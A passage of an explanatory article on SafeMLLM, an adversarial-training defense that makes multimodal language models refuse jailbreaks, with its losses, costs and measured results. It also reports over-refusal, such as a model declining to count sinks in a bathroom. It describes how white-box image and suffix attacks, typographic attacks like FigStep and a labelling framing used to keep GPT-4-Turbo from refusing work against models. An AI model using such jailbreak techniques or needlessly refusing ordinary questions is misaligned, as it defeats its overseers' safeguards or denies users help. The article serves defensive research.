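# SafeMLLM: adversarial training of multimodal language models against visual jailbreaks

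## Visual jailbreaks and the defenses that came before

SafeMLLM is a training method for multimodal large language models (MLLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text. It aims to make a model refuse harmful requests even when an attacker has optimised the image or the wording against that model. Yin, Cao and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*, a preprint posted on arXiv in February 2025. The six authors are Ziyi Yin, Yuanpu Cao, Jinghui Chen and Fenglong Ma of Pennsylvania State University, Han Liu of Dalian University of Technology and Ting Wang of Stony Brook University. The paper later appeared at CVPR 2026, a computer-vision conference.

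Weights for one protected model, *SafeMLLM-LLaVA-7B*, are public on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The download contains low-rank additions to the weights of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open MLLM from 2023, and new weights for the part that connects vision to language. It works only with the original LLaVA weights.

A jailbreak is an input built to make a model comply with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. Most early jailbreaks were prompts that people wrote by hand, using role-play and similar tricks. From 2023, researchers showed that optimisation could find jailbreaks automatically, and that images made this easier.

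### How a picture reaches the language model

These MLLMs have three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into feature vectors. A small network, called the adapter or projector, maps those vectors into the space of token embeddings, the vectors that represent pieces of text in the language model. The language model then processes the picture's vectors followed by the question's as one sequence and writes an answer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the encoder takes pictures of 336 by 336 pixels, the adapter has two layers, and the language model is derived from Vicuna, an open chat model. A picture takes up 576 vectors in the sequence in LLaVA-13B but only 64 in MiniGPT-4-7B, another model on which Yin and colleagues tested their method.

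Text is made of discrete tokens, so an attacker who works with text must swap one token for another, check whether the harmful answer became more likely, and try again. An attacker can optimize an image much more directly because every step from pixel to output probability is differentiable. The attacker can compute how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the probability of the harmful answer, then change all the pixels at once to raise it.

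Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, compared the image and text search spaces for MiniGPT-4. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 32 token positions and allows about 10^362507 different pixel settings, while 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000 words allow 10^128 combinations. A huge space can also be hard to search, so the computation each attack needs is better evidence than the size of its search space. With the same number of iterations, their text version of the attack needed roughly 12 times as much computation as the image version. Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, also found image optimisation far more efficient. They pointed out that a jailbreaking image acts through the embeddings that reach the language model, which matters for SafeMLLM's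 design.

All of this assumes white-box access, meaning the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker sees only outputs. White-box access is normal for open models, and Yin and colleagues assume that the defender publishes the tuned weights and the attacker starts from them. According to the model card for the released weights, ordinary use takes about 18 GB of graphics memory and an image-optimising attack takes about 26 GB, so the attacker does not need much more hardware than the user. Keeping the weights secret gives only partial protection. Niu and colleagues optimised an image on some models and used it on others that were not part of the optimisation, where it succeeded between 28% and 59% of the time.

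Multimodal models were also less safe on text alone. Turning a language model into an MLLM usually means fine-tuning it on images paired with questions, and Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, showed that this makes the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. They gave the same text, without images, to several MLLMs and to the language models they were built on. Llama2-7B-Chat complied with none of the harmful instructions in AdvBench, a standard test set, while MiniGPT-v2, which is built on it, complied with 19%. Part of the cause was harmful material in the fine-tuning data. An automatic classifier flagged 247 samples in LLaVA's data, but retraining LLaVA without them recovered only some of the lost safety.

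### The six test attacks

Yin and colleagues tested SafeMLLM against six attacks from 2023 and early 2024. Two of them optimise an image. ImgJP, from Niu and colleagues, searches for a single image that makes the model begin its reply affirmatively ("Sure, here is ...") to many harmful queries, including queries not used in the search. Visual Adversarial Attack (VAA), from Qi and colleagues, fits an image to 66 derogatory sentences without using any queries, yet the resulting image also got models to follow unrelated harmful instructions.

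Two more attacks optimise text. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), proposed by Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, appends a string of tokens, usually gibberish, to the harmful query. *AutoDAN*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), instead uses a genetic algorithm to produce a separate, readable prompt for each query.

FigStep and MM-SafetyBench need no gradients, so a black-box attacker can use them. Both put the harmful content in the picture and keep the typed request innocuous. FigStep shows the harmful question as written words, while MM-SafetyBench combines a generated picture of the subject with its keyword. A model that has learned to refuse only harmful typed text would not refuse these requests.

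### Teaching refusals by example

The obvious remedy is to train the model on harmful multimodal requests paired with good refusals. Zong and colleagues built the first public dataset for this, VLGuard. Its training set has 2,000 images and about 3,000 instruction-response pairs written by GPT-4 with vision. Each harmful image comes with one instruction and a reply that declines and explains why. Each harmless image comes with two instructions, one to answer and one to refuse, so the image alone doesn't determine whether the model should refuse.

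Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples worked well on the attacks it was meant for. FigStep's attack success rate (the share of harmful queries that get a harmful answer) fell from 90.4% to zero. The training took less than an hour on two A100 processors. The ordinary examples were necessary. Before fine-tuning, the model answered 91% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. After fine-tuning, it answered 81% if the ordinary examples were included and 42% if they weren't. Zong and colleagues also tried text-only safety data, but the refusals learned from text did not carry over to pictures, and FigStep still succeeded 87% of the time.

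Fine-tuning makes a model likely to refuse inputs that resemble the training examples. An attacker with the weights can then search for an input on which the tuned model still complies. Nothing in the training countered that input, because it did not exist yet. Zong and colleagues acknowledged that a gradient search can use the weights fine-tuned with their method, VLGuard, to find a new adversarial image. They aimed to defend only against black-box attacks and left white-box defense to future work. Yin and colleagues later confirmed by experiment that VLGuard does not withstand white-box attacks.

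### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the training loop. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, give the standard form, which comes from work on image classifiers:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\; \max_{\delta\in T(x)}\; L\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Here *x* is an input from the dataset *D*, which holds |*D*| examples, *y* is the correct output, *f* is the model with weights *θ*, and *L* is the loss, which is high when the model's output is wrong. In the inner maximum, the attacker picks the change *δ* from the permitted set *T(x)* that makes the loss highest. In the outer minimum, the defender chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that change. Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a large network, so in practice training alternates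 between a few attack steps with the weights fixed and a weight update with the attack fixed.

Chat models need a small change. A classifier fails if it gives any wrong label, whereas a jailbreaker wants one particular kind of answer. The inner step therefore searches for the change that makes an affirmative response *c* most likely, and the outer step raises the probability of a refusal *r* under that change while lowering that of *c*:

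$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\delta\in T(x)}\log p_{\theta}(c\mid x+\delta),\qquad \min_{\theta}\; -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\left[\log p_{\theta}(r\mid x+\delta^{*})-\log p_{\theta}(c\mid x+\delta^{*})\right]$$

A model can satisfy this objective by refusing everything, so most versions add a utility loss, which rewards normal answers to harmless questions. The three methods below share this structure, apart from details of the loss. They differ mainly in *T(x)*, the set of changes the simulated attacker may make, which is also the part that images complicate. All three are from 2024, and their developers tested them on text-only models.

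**R2D2** (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) lets the simulated attacker write real text. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) used GCG for the inner step, but GCG took 20 minutes to produce one attack string on a 7-billion-parameter model. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 attack strings throughout training. Each iteration draws eight, improves them by five GCG steps against the current weights, and trains the model to refuse them. Every 50 iterations, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. Training still took 16 hours on eight A100s. GCG then succeeded against the R2D2 model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat.

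The gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as having another language model rewrite the request, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need several kinds of attack. The defense may also be weaker against images. The embeddings of an optimised image need not match any string of tokens, so R2D2's attacker could never have produced them. *HarmBench* includes image attacks, and the gradient-based ones did well against the multimodal models it covers, but its own defense trained only on text.

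**CAT** (continuous adversarial training), the method of Xhonneux and colleagues, shifts the embedding of each token in the harmful prompt by a small amount, up to a fixed radius ε, instead of searching for words. The attacker can follow the gradient directly, and ten steps are enough. For the 7B models, ε was between 0.05 and 0.075, relative to the average size of a token embedding. Training took 299 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2, yet it still made models more robust to GCG and AutoDAN, whose attacks consist of real tokens. CAT was also less prone to over-refusal than R2D2, which Xhonneux and colleagues found often refused harmless requests when tested with the chat formatting that real users get. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) first explained why shifted embeddings should help against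 real words, by proving a bound for a simplified kind of transformer.

CAT is closer to an image attack, since both work with continuous vectors. But its attacker can only shift the vectors of words already in the query, each by at most ε. An image adds dozens or hundreds of new vectors in front of the query, and these don't have to be within ε of any word's vector.

**Latent adversarial training** applies the perturbation deeper in the network, to its internal activations. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturb activations at four layers spread through the network, only at the positions of the prompt, and limit the size of the change at each layer. They hoped that inner layers represent more abstract features, so that training there would remove harmful behaviour more thoroughly than training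 on inputs does. Combined with CAT-style embedding perturbations, the method gave the best average robustness of those they compared on Llama2-7B-chat, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2. They still found jailbreaks by hand for their Llama 3 version.

This method can also be applied to images, because image vectors pass through the same inner layers as text, but the computation it requires is an obstacle. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate that for text classifiers, an eight-step inner attack alone takes about two-thirds of the computation. A picture in the prompt adds several hundred positions for the network to process at each of those steps.

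An easy way to apply these methods to an MLLM is to train the language model by itself, then reconnect it to the vision encoder and adapter. Yin and colleagues did this with R2D2 and CAT to get baselines for comparison. This training includes no images, and the failure of text-only safety data against FigStep gives little reason to expect the robustness to carry over to visual attacks. SafeMLLM instead trains the assembled model, updating the adapter and language model together while keeping the vision encoder fixed. Its simulated attacker, the CoE-Attack, optimises embeddings placed before and after the query, where an adversarial image and an adversarial suffix would sit. Yin and colleagues know of no earlier work that used adversarial training to defend an MLLM against jailbreaks.

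## How SafeMLLM trains a model

Each of SafeMLLM's 250 training iterations has two steps. Step I, the CoE-Attack (contrastive embedding attack), optimises embeddings against the current weights. Step II updates the weights so that the model refuses despite these embeddings. The next iteration takes new questions and attacks the updated weights.

### Questions and paired responses

Each iteration begins by randomly sampling four harmful questions from a pool of 100. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the questions and people checked them. One question in the pool asks how to contain a riot with violent force.

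For each question $x_n$, GPT-4-Turbo writes two short responses. The affirmative response $c_n$ is the opening of a compliant answer, such as "Sure, here are steps to ...", and the refusal $r_n$ declines to answer. Yin and colleagues use only the opening because writing full harmful answers tailored to each question would take manual work. As with ImgJP, the opening is enough because a model that has started to comply usually continues. The training therefore makes compliant openings less likely but does not directly address the harmful content that would follow them.

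The prompt for the affirmative responses describes the task as labelling and states that GPT-4-Turbo is not giving malicious answers, presumably to stop it from refusing. Both prompts require a different sentence structure each time, and the refusal prompt forbids generic lines like "Sorry, I cannot assist with that." Because the targets vary, the attack can't succeed just by making one stock phrase likely. In the pseudocode, GPT-4-Turbo generates the responses inside the training loop, so a question can get new ones each time it comes up, which is ten times per run on average.

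### Step I: the attack

Yin and colleagues thought that the obvious way to simulate a strong multimodal attacker, optimising an image and a text suffix together, would take too much computation. The suffix needs a greedy search through the vocabulary, and every change to the image has to go through the vision encoder.

The CoE-Attack optimises embeddings directly. It uses two matrices, $P^h$ and $P^t$, each with *K* = 8 rows. Each row is a vector the same length as a token embedding (4,096 numbers in LLaVA-7B). Both start as embeddings of random words. $P^h$ goes before the question in place of an image, and $P^t$ goes after it in place of a suffix.

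All four questions share the same two matrices, so the attack has to find vectors that work on several questions at once. Unlike CAT's attacker, the CoE-Attack does not change the question's own vectors, and only the number and size of its steps limit how far the vectors in its matrices can move.

The attack minimises a loss with two terms. The first, the target loss, is low when the affirmative responses are likely:

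$$L_{\text{adv}}^{\text{target}}=-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(c_n\mid P^h,x_n,P^t)$$

*N* is the number of questions, here four, and *p* is the probability the current model assigns to the whole response. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a value of −10 for a response of 20 tokens means a probability of about 0.6 per token.

An attack can make the affirmative response much more likely and still fail, because the refusal may remain more likely still. The second term, the contrastive loss, compares the two. For each question, let $d_n$ be the log-probability of the affirmative response minus that of the refusal, both computed with the attack vectors in place:

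$$L_{\text{adv}}^{\text{contra}}=-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\sigma(d_n)$$

The sigmoid function, $\sigma(d)=1/(1+e^{-d})$, turns the gap *d* between the two log-probabilities into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the affirmative response has a log-probability of −10 and the refusal −6, which makes the refusal about 55 times as likely. The gap is −4, σ(−4) is about 0.018, and the loss is about 4.02. If the attack lowers the refusal's log-probability to −14 while the affirmative response stays at −10, the gap becomes +4 and the loss falls to about 0.02.

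The full attack loss adds the two terms, with a weight λ = 0.1 on the second:

$$L_{\text{adv}}=L_{\text{adv}}^{\text{target}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{adv}}^{\text{contra}}$$

With this weight, the target loss contributes most of the gradient. Its gradient pushes the log-probability of the affirmative response up with a constant strength of 1. The contrastive loss also pushes it up, with strength $\lambda\sigma(-d)$, and pushes the log-probability of the refusal down equally. In the example, this strength is about 0.098 when the refusal is ahead and about 0.002 once the affirmative response is ahead by 4.

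A loss that only penalised the refusal's log-probability would be simpler, but its push would never weaken, however unlikely the refusal became, and Yin and colleagues warn that this can make the model produce meaningless text. The contrastive push is small, but MiniGPT-4-13B and InstructBLIP-13B were clearly less robust when trained without it.

The attack takes 40 gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.001. Each step changes only the 16 vectors. At the next training iteration, the matrices start again from random words, because the questions have changed.

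### Step II: the defense

The defender's loss is the attacker's loss with the two responses swapped. It uses the vectors from the last attack step, $P_M^h$ and $P_M^t$, where *M* = 40:

$$L_{\text{def}}^{\text{target}}=-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(r_n\mid P_M^h,x_n,P_M^t)$$

$$L_{\text{def}}^{\text{contra}}=-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big[\log p(r_n\mid P_M^h,x_n,P_M^t)-\log p(c_n\mid P_M^h,x_n,P_M^t)\big]$$

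$$L_{\text{def}}=L_{\text{def}}^{\text{target}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{def}}^{\text{contra}}$$

The defender's target loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely, and its contrastive loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the affirmative response. With log-probabilities of −10 for the affirmative response and −14 for the refusal, the contrastive loss is 0.02 for the attacker and 4.02 for the defender.

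Step II also includes a utility loss, computed on ordinary questions about pictures:

$$L_{\text{utility}}=-\sum_{j=1}^{H}\log p(y_j\mid I_j,q_j)$$

Here $I_j$ is an image, $q_j$ a harmless question about it and $y_j$ the reference answer. Each iteration uses *H* = 4 such examples from a set of 500. The set comes from LLaVA-Instruct-80K, a public collection of questions about images with answers by GPT-4. When Yin and colleagues asked a model trained without this loss how many sinks were in a bathroom, it declined to answer on safety grounds.

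Attack vectors appear only in the harmful examples, which contain no images. The harmless examples contain real images. Training would therefore not penalize a model for refusing whenever attack vectors are present, whatever the question.

The training adds $L_{\text{def}}$ and $L_{\text{utility}}$ with equal weight and updates the model once. It updates the language model with LoRA, which keeps each original weight matrix fixed and learns a correction to add to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, so it has far fewer numbers to train than the original matrix. According to the model card on Hugging Face, the released LLaVA-7B version has these corrections in the attention and feed-forward layers, while training changes the adapter's own weights directly.

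The attack vectors enter the model after the adapter, where image vectors would arrive. The defense loss therefore has no gradient with respect to the adapter, and only the utility loss updates the adapter. Any robustness gained from training on the attacks has to come from changes in the language model.

The initial learning rate for the weights is 0.001. A full run of 250 iterations takes about four hours on one A100, far less than R2D2 needed. Yin and colleagues also varied two settings on MiniGPT-4-13B and measured how often ImgJP succeeded. Protection improved as they raised λ from 0.001 to 0.1, but hardly changed from there up to 10. Adding vectors to each matrix helped at first, but 64 did worse, which they attribute to harder training. They chose eight as a compromise between protection and the computation required.

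### Why the gap alone is not enough

The contrastive loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities. For the defender, a refusal at −6 and an affirmative response at −10 give a loss of about 0.02. A refusal at −100 and an affirmative response at −104 give the same loss, although the model would practically never produce either, and the contrastive loss doesn't constrain what it writes instead. The target loss is 6 in the first case and 100 in the second.

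Yin and colleagues saw this failure when they trained MiniGPT-4-13B and InstructBLIP-13B with the contrastive losses alone. Every 50 iterations, they recorded the average log-probability of the affirmative responses and the refusals after each attack step. Early in training, the full attack quickly made the affirmative responses more likely, but the contrastive-only attack did not. Later, both versions produced a wide gap between the two log-probabilities. The full version gave refusals a high probability even under attack, while the contrastive-only version made both responses very unlikely.

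The models' outputs match these measurements. When Yin and colleagues gave the contrastive-only models the training questions with the attack vectors in place, the models often produced repeated words ("safe safe ...") or long strings of fragments such as "ands", "iss" and "ful". Models trained with the target losses included gave coherent refusals that mentioned the subject of the question. Garbled text is useless to both attackers and ordinary users, and Yin and colleagues report that such outputs also hurt the model's utility.

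The experiment removes the target loss from the attack and the defense at the same time, so it doesn't separate the two effects. Judging by the formulas, the weak early attack comes from the missing attack term. The garbled text more likely comes from the missing defense term, because only the defense changes the model's weights.

The same problem occurs in direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train chat models on pairs of better and worse answers. DPO also rewards a gap between log-probabilities. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) analysed a family of such losses, and SafeMLLM's contrastive loss has the same form. In one test, they trained the small model OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer the answer "No" to "Never". The gap between the two answers widened, but the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes"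 became more likely.

When they used this kind of training to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. A defense that trained only on the gap could therefore make a model comply with unsafe requests more often, which is worse than producing garbled text.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) explains that pushing down an already very unlikely response teaches the model little about which answer is better, but can still move probability towards whatever outputs are already likely. The sigmoid in SafeMLLM's contrastive loss weakens the push once the gap between the two responses is wide, but it doesn't account for how unlikely both have become.

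SafeMLLM's target loss rewards the preferred response directly, which is a common remedy. *SLIME* (2026) adds such a term to preference training for the same reason but, unlike SafeMLLM, also applies a penalty when tokens of the rejected response become extremely unlikely.

The remedy has limits. Razin and colleagues got better results by removing training pairs whose two responses had similar internal representations in the model. In the experiments of *ECHO* (2026), directly rewarding the preferred response delayed the internal drift that ends in collapsed text but did not eliminate it. SafeMLLM probably reduces the risk by giving the gap only a tenth of the weight of the target loss and training for only 250 iterations, but a much longer run might still have this problem.

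### Eight vectors in place of an image

Most of the computation goes into the attack. Each attack step scores two responses to each of four questions, so 40 steps score 320 responses. The update then scores eight more, plus four answers to harmless questions. A longer input adds computation to every attack step, and in LLaVA an image adds 576 vectors to the input, while $P^h$ adds eight.

Yin and colleagues compared this method with two ways of attacking through an image. The first replaces $P^h$ with a real image and optimises its pixels, while keeping the eight vectors after the question. Each step then has to run the vision encoder and process a longer sequence. The second extends latent adversarial training to images by perturbing the image and text vectors at the embedding layer and at four layers inside the language model. They trained LLaVA-7B and LLaVA-13B with each method, then attacked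 the trained models with ImgJP.

| Model | What the attack changes | Seconds per iteration | Hours for 250 iterations | GPU memory (GB) | ImgJP success rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-7B | Eight vectors on each side (SafeMLLM) | 20.73 | 1.4 | 30.3 | 6% |
| LLaVA-7B | Latent vectors | 55.74 | 3.9 | 31.9 | 10% |
| LLaVA-7B | Image pixels | 84.42 | 5.9 | 32.9 | 5% |
| LLaVA-13B | Eight vectors on each side (SafeMLLM) | 38.70 | 2.7 | 57.5 | 0% |
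| LLaVA-13B | Latent vectors | 192.39 | 13.4 | 64.2 | 3% |
| LLaVA-13B | Image pixels | 263.56 | 18.3 | 66.1 | 0% |

The hours are the time per iteration multiplied by 250. The result for SafeMLLM is less than the four hours that Yin and colleagues report for a full run, but that figure may include work outside the two steps.

On LLaVA-13B, optimising pixels takes almost seven times as long as SafeMLLM, and perturbing latent vectors takes about five times as long. On LLaVA-7B, they take about four times and just under three times as long, respectively. Memory use differs much less, and even the most demanding version would fit on an 80 GB A100, so in practice SafeMLLM mainly saves time.

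The extra computation did not clearly improve protection. ImgJP's success rate comes from 100 test questions, so the difference between 5% and 6% on LLaVA-7B is a single answer. On LLaVA-13B, SafeMLLM and the pixel version both stopped every attack, so the test doesn't show which is stronger. Latent perturbation did slightly worse on both models, by three or four answers compared with SafeMLLM.

The comparison covers only LLaVA, where an image takes up an unusually large part of the input. SafeMLLM would probably save less time on MiniGPT-4-7B, which uses far fewer vectors per image.

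## What the experiments found

Yin and colleagues tested SafeMLLM on six open models, which were versions of MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 with about 7 billion (7B) and about 13 billion (13B) parameters. LLaVA-1.5 uses the language model Vicuna 1.5, and InstructBLIP uses the older Vicuna 1.1. MiniGPT-4 uses Llama 2 at 7B and the first release of Vicuna at 13B. Some of the differences in the results probably come from these different language models.

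The figures below come from the February 2025 preprint, which gives results for all six models. The conference version, which Yin and colleagues published at CVPR 2026, may have different figures. Its abstract refers to "multiple MLLMs" where the preprint has six, and the Hugging Face model card cites results under table numbers that do not match the preprint's.

### How they ran the attacks

Yin and colleagues ran the white-box attacks from scratch on each defended model, so the attacker's gradients came from the defended weights. Reusing an attack image made with the original model would have been a much easier test for the defenses.

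ImgJP optimised one image over 100 steps on 25 harmful questions, and the test paired that image with 100 other questions from AdvBench. VAA optimised its image over 5,000 steps and was tested on 40 harmful instructions. Neither attack limited how much the pixels could change. GCG optimised a 32-token suffix over 500 steps, using 25 questions for the search and 100 others for the test. AutoDAN ran a separate 100-step search for each of its 100 questions. FigStep and MM-SafetyBench involve no search. FigStep's test set has 50 picture-and-request pairs, and MM-SafetyBench's has 162.

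GPT-4-Turbo judged every reply and was told to count one as harmful only if it gave detailed harmful or illegal content, with or without a disclaimer. For example, under the ImgJP attack, LLaVA-13B was asked for a tutorial on insider trading. The model trained with VLGuard warned that this is a serious crime and then listed the steps, which counts as harmful. The model trained with R2D2 wrote only one sentence, saying that such a tutorial exists and is unethical, which counts as safe because it contains no instructions.

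Under this rule, a model that produced only gibberish would have an attack success rate (ASR) of zero. A low ASR is therefore good only if the model still answers ordinary questions well.

The rates also depend heavily on the questions and the judging. Yin and colleagues found that FigStep succeeded 40% of the time against the original LLaVA-7B, while Zong and colleagues had measured 90.4% for the same model. FigStep's questions include requests for legal, financial and health advice, and a judge looking for detailed harmful content may well rate many of the answers harmless. Comparing defenses within one study is more reliable than comparing rates across studies.

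### Attack success rates

The table gives the average ASR over the six models, in percent.

| Attack | Test items per model | Original | R2D2 | CAT | SafeMLLM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ImgJP (image) | 100 | 64.00 | 32.00 | 19.83 | 1.50 |
| VAA (image) | 40 | 35.83 | 12.00 | 4.58 | 0.42 |
| GCG (text) | 100 | 59.00 | 23.17 | 9.67 | 0.00 |
| AutoDAN (text) | 100 | 81.17 | 41.33 | 26.00 | 0.17 |
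| FigStep (image and text) | 50 | 35.00 | 26.00 | 18.67 | 0.00 |
| MM-SafetyBench (image and text) | 162 | 16.46 | 11.42 | 7.92 | 0.10 |

When the results are converted to counts, the original models gave harmful answers in 1,576 of 3,312 tests. Models trained with CAT gave 477 harmful answers, and models trained with SafeMLLM gave 12.

Eleven of those 12 came from the 7B models. Yin and colleagues suggest that the larger models did better because they have more trainable parameters. That may be right, but 12 answers are limited evidence, and the two sizes of MiniGPT-4 also use different language models. LLaVA-7B was the weakest of the six models on this measure, producing seven of the 12 answers, six of them under ImgJP. It is also the model whose protected weights are public.

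VLGuard's developers released tuned weights only for LLaVA, so the comparison with VLGuard covers only LLaVA-7B and LLaVA-13B. Each cell gives the ASR in percent for the 7B model, then the 13B model.

| Attack | Original | VLGuard | CAT | SafeMLLM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ImgJP | 75 / 59 | 88 / 36 | 9 / 4 | 6 / 0 |
| VAA | 42.5 / 55 | 10 / 7.5 | 2.5 / 2.5 | 0 / 0 |
| GCG | 62 / 64 | 79 / 26 | 3 / 3 | 0 / 0 |
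| AutoDAN | 89 / 76 | 81 / 61 | 27 / 31 | 1 / 0 |
| FigStep | 40 / 46 | 2 / 0 | 12 / 22 | 0 / 0 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 21.6 / 29.0 | 0 / 0 | 8.0 / 8.6 | 0 / 0 |

VLGuard almost entirely stopped the two black-box attacks, whose pictures resemble its training data. Against ImgJP and GCG, LLaVA-7B did worse with VLGuard than with no defense. VLGuard did reduce the success rate of VAA, another white-box attack, from 42.5% to 10% on LLaVA-7B and from 55% to 7.5% on LLaVA-13B, so Yin and colleagues' conclusion that it cannot defend against white-box attacks is a little too strong. Refusal training may be enough to weaken VAA because the attack fits its image to derogatory sentences and never searches for a way past the refusal of a particular request.

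Yin and colleagues measured a fall in FigStep's success rate from 46% to zero. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025), an outside study, reports a similar fall on LLaVA-1.5-13B, from 50% to zero, with each of three variants of VLGuard training.

More surprisingly, CAT cut ImgJP's success rate on LLaVA-7B from 75% to 9%, even though it trained only the language model, on text. R2D2, which also trains on text alone, only reduced it to 61%. The difference fits Yin and colleagues' argument that training on discrete text, as R2D2 does and CAT does not, leaves a model exposed to continuous noise. CAT's result also means that much of the protection against images on LLaVA doesn't require SafeMLLM's vectors around the question.

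SafeMLLM's lead over CAT is much clearer in other results. On MiniGPT-4-13B, ImgJP succeeded 50% of the time against CAT and never against SafeMLLM. AutoDAN succeeded against CAT on every model, at rates from 7% to 39%.

FigStep also succeeded fairly often against CAT and R2D2. Yin and colleagues attribute this to these methods putting harmful content mainly into text, but that can't be the whole explanation, because SafeMLLM's harmful training questions are also text and it stopped FigStep completely. In *Rethinking Bottlenecks*, FigStep succeeded only 3.6% of the time against a version of LLaVA-13B fine-tuned on text, although Zong and colleagues had found that text-only safety data barely helped. Whether refusals carry over from typed questions to pictures of questions seems to depend on details of the training that nobody has isolated.

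The comparison with CAT and R2D2 has a similar limitation. SafeMLLM differs from them in its attack, its loss, its training questions and its use of the assembled model with real images. The main results show that SafeMLLM as a whole works better on these tests, but not which of these differences account for the gain.

### What the zeros allow

Thirty of SafeMLLM's 36 results are exactly zero. If an attack really succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result still leaves reasonably plausible:

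$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

When a test records no successful attacks, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3% for the 100 questions of ImgJP, GCG or AutoDAN, about 6% for FigStep's 50 questions, about 7% for VAA's 40 instructions, and just under 2% for MM-SafetyBench's 162 items. On LLaVA-7B, ImgJP succeeded six times against SafeMLLM and nine times against CAT. Six successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 13%, so the test does not establish that SafeMLLM beats CAT there. Chance could not plausibly explain a gap like 50 to zero on MiniGPT-4-13B.

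These limits are also somewhat optimistic because the trials are not independent. All 100 ImgJP tests on a model use the same optimised image, and all 100 GCG tests use the same suffix. If the search for that image or suffix went badly, all 100 tests would fail. The 3% limit covers only how often this one image would work on further questions of the same kind. A search from a different starting point could find a better image, and an attacker can run many searches and keep the best result. This problem affects AutoDAN's figures less because AutoDAN runs a separate search for each question. Its one success in 600 tests is therefore stronger evidence than GCG's zero in 600, at least with respect to bad luck in the search.

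### Removing parts of the method

Yin and colleagues tested which parts of SafeMLLM matter by retraining the three 13B models with one part removed each time and attacking them with ImgJP. The figures are ASR in percent, each measured on 100 questions.

| Part removed | MiniGPT-4-13B | InstructBLIP-13B | LLaVA-13B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (full SafeMLLM) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vectors before the question | 5 | 23 | 1 |
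| Vectors after the question | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Target losses | 8 | 20 | 0 |
| Contrastive losses | 23 | 18 | 0 |

Removing the contrastive losses worsened results the most on average. The experiment removed them from both the attack and the defense at once, so it isn't clear whether the decline came from a weaker simulated attacker or from weaker training against compliance.

The vectors before the question stand in for an image, so it makes sense that they were important on InstructBLIP against ImgJP, an image attack. The vectors after the question stand in for a text suffix. They changed the result by one or two answers, which could be chance, but the experiment used only ImgJP, and GCG would be the natural test of their value. The case for keeping them is therefore based on the design argument.

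The changes hardly affected LLaVA-13B's results. Yin and colleagues attribute this to Vicuna 1.5, which they describe as already aligned for safety. Alignment alone did not protect the model, since ImgJP succeeded 59% of the time against the original LLaVA-13B. One plausible explanation is that Vicuna 1.5 had already learned to refuse well, and almost any adversarial training was enough to make those refusals hold up against this attack. CAT's 4% on the same model fits this explanation. However, the test can't rank the versions when they all score zero or one in 100, and a stronger attack might still separate them.

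Yin and colleagues used ImgJP on MiniGPT-4-13B to choose the number of vectors and λ, the weight on the contrastive losses. They chose λ = 0.1 because it gave the lowest ASR, but the results for 0.1 and 10 differ by only two percentage points, or two answers in 100, which is too few to identify a best value. In practice, λ needs no careful tuning as long as it isn't very small.

The main results include the same attack and model, so the zero for ImgJP on MiniGPT-4-13B slightly overstates how well SafeMLLM works. The results for other models and attacks are less affected because Yin and colleagues kept the settings fixed for them.

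### Answers to ordinary questions

The first utility test used 100 questions about pictures from LLaVA-Instruct-80K that did not overlap with the training examples. GPT-4-Turbo scored each answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. For the 13B models, Yin and colleagues compared the full method with a version trained without the utility loss.

| Model | Full SafeMLLM | Without the utility loss |
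|---|---:|---:|
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 6.81 | 2.10 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 7.34 | 1.97 |
| LLaVA-13B | 7.45 | 7.29 |

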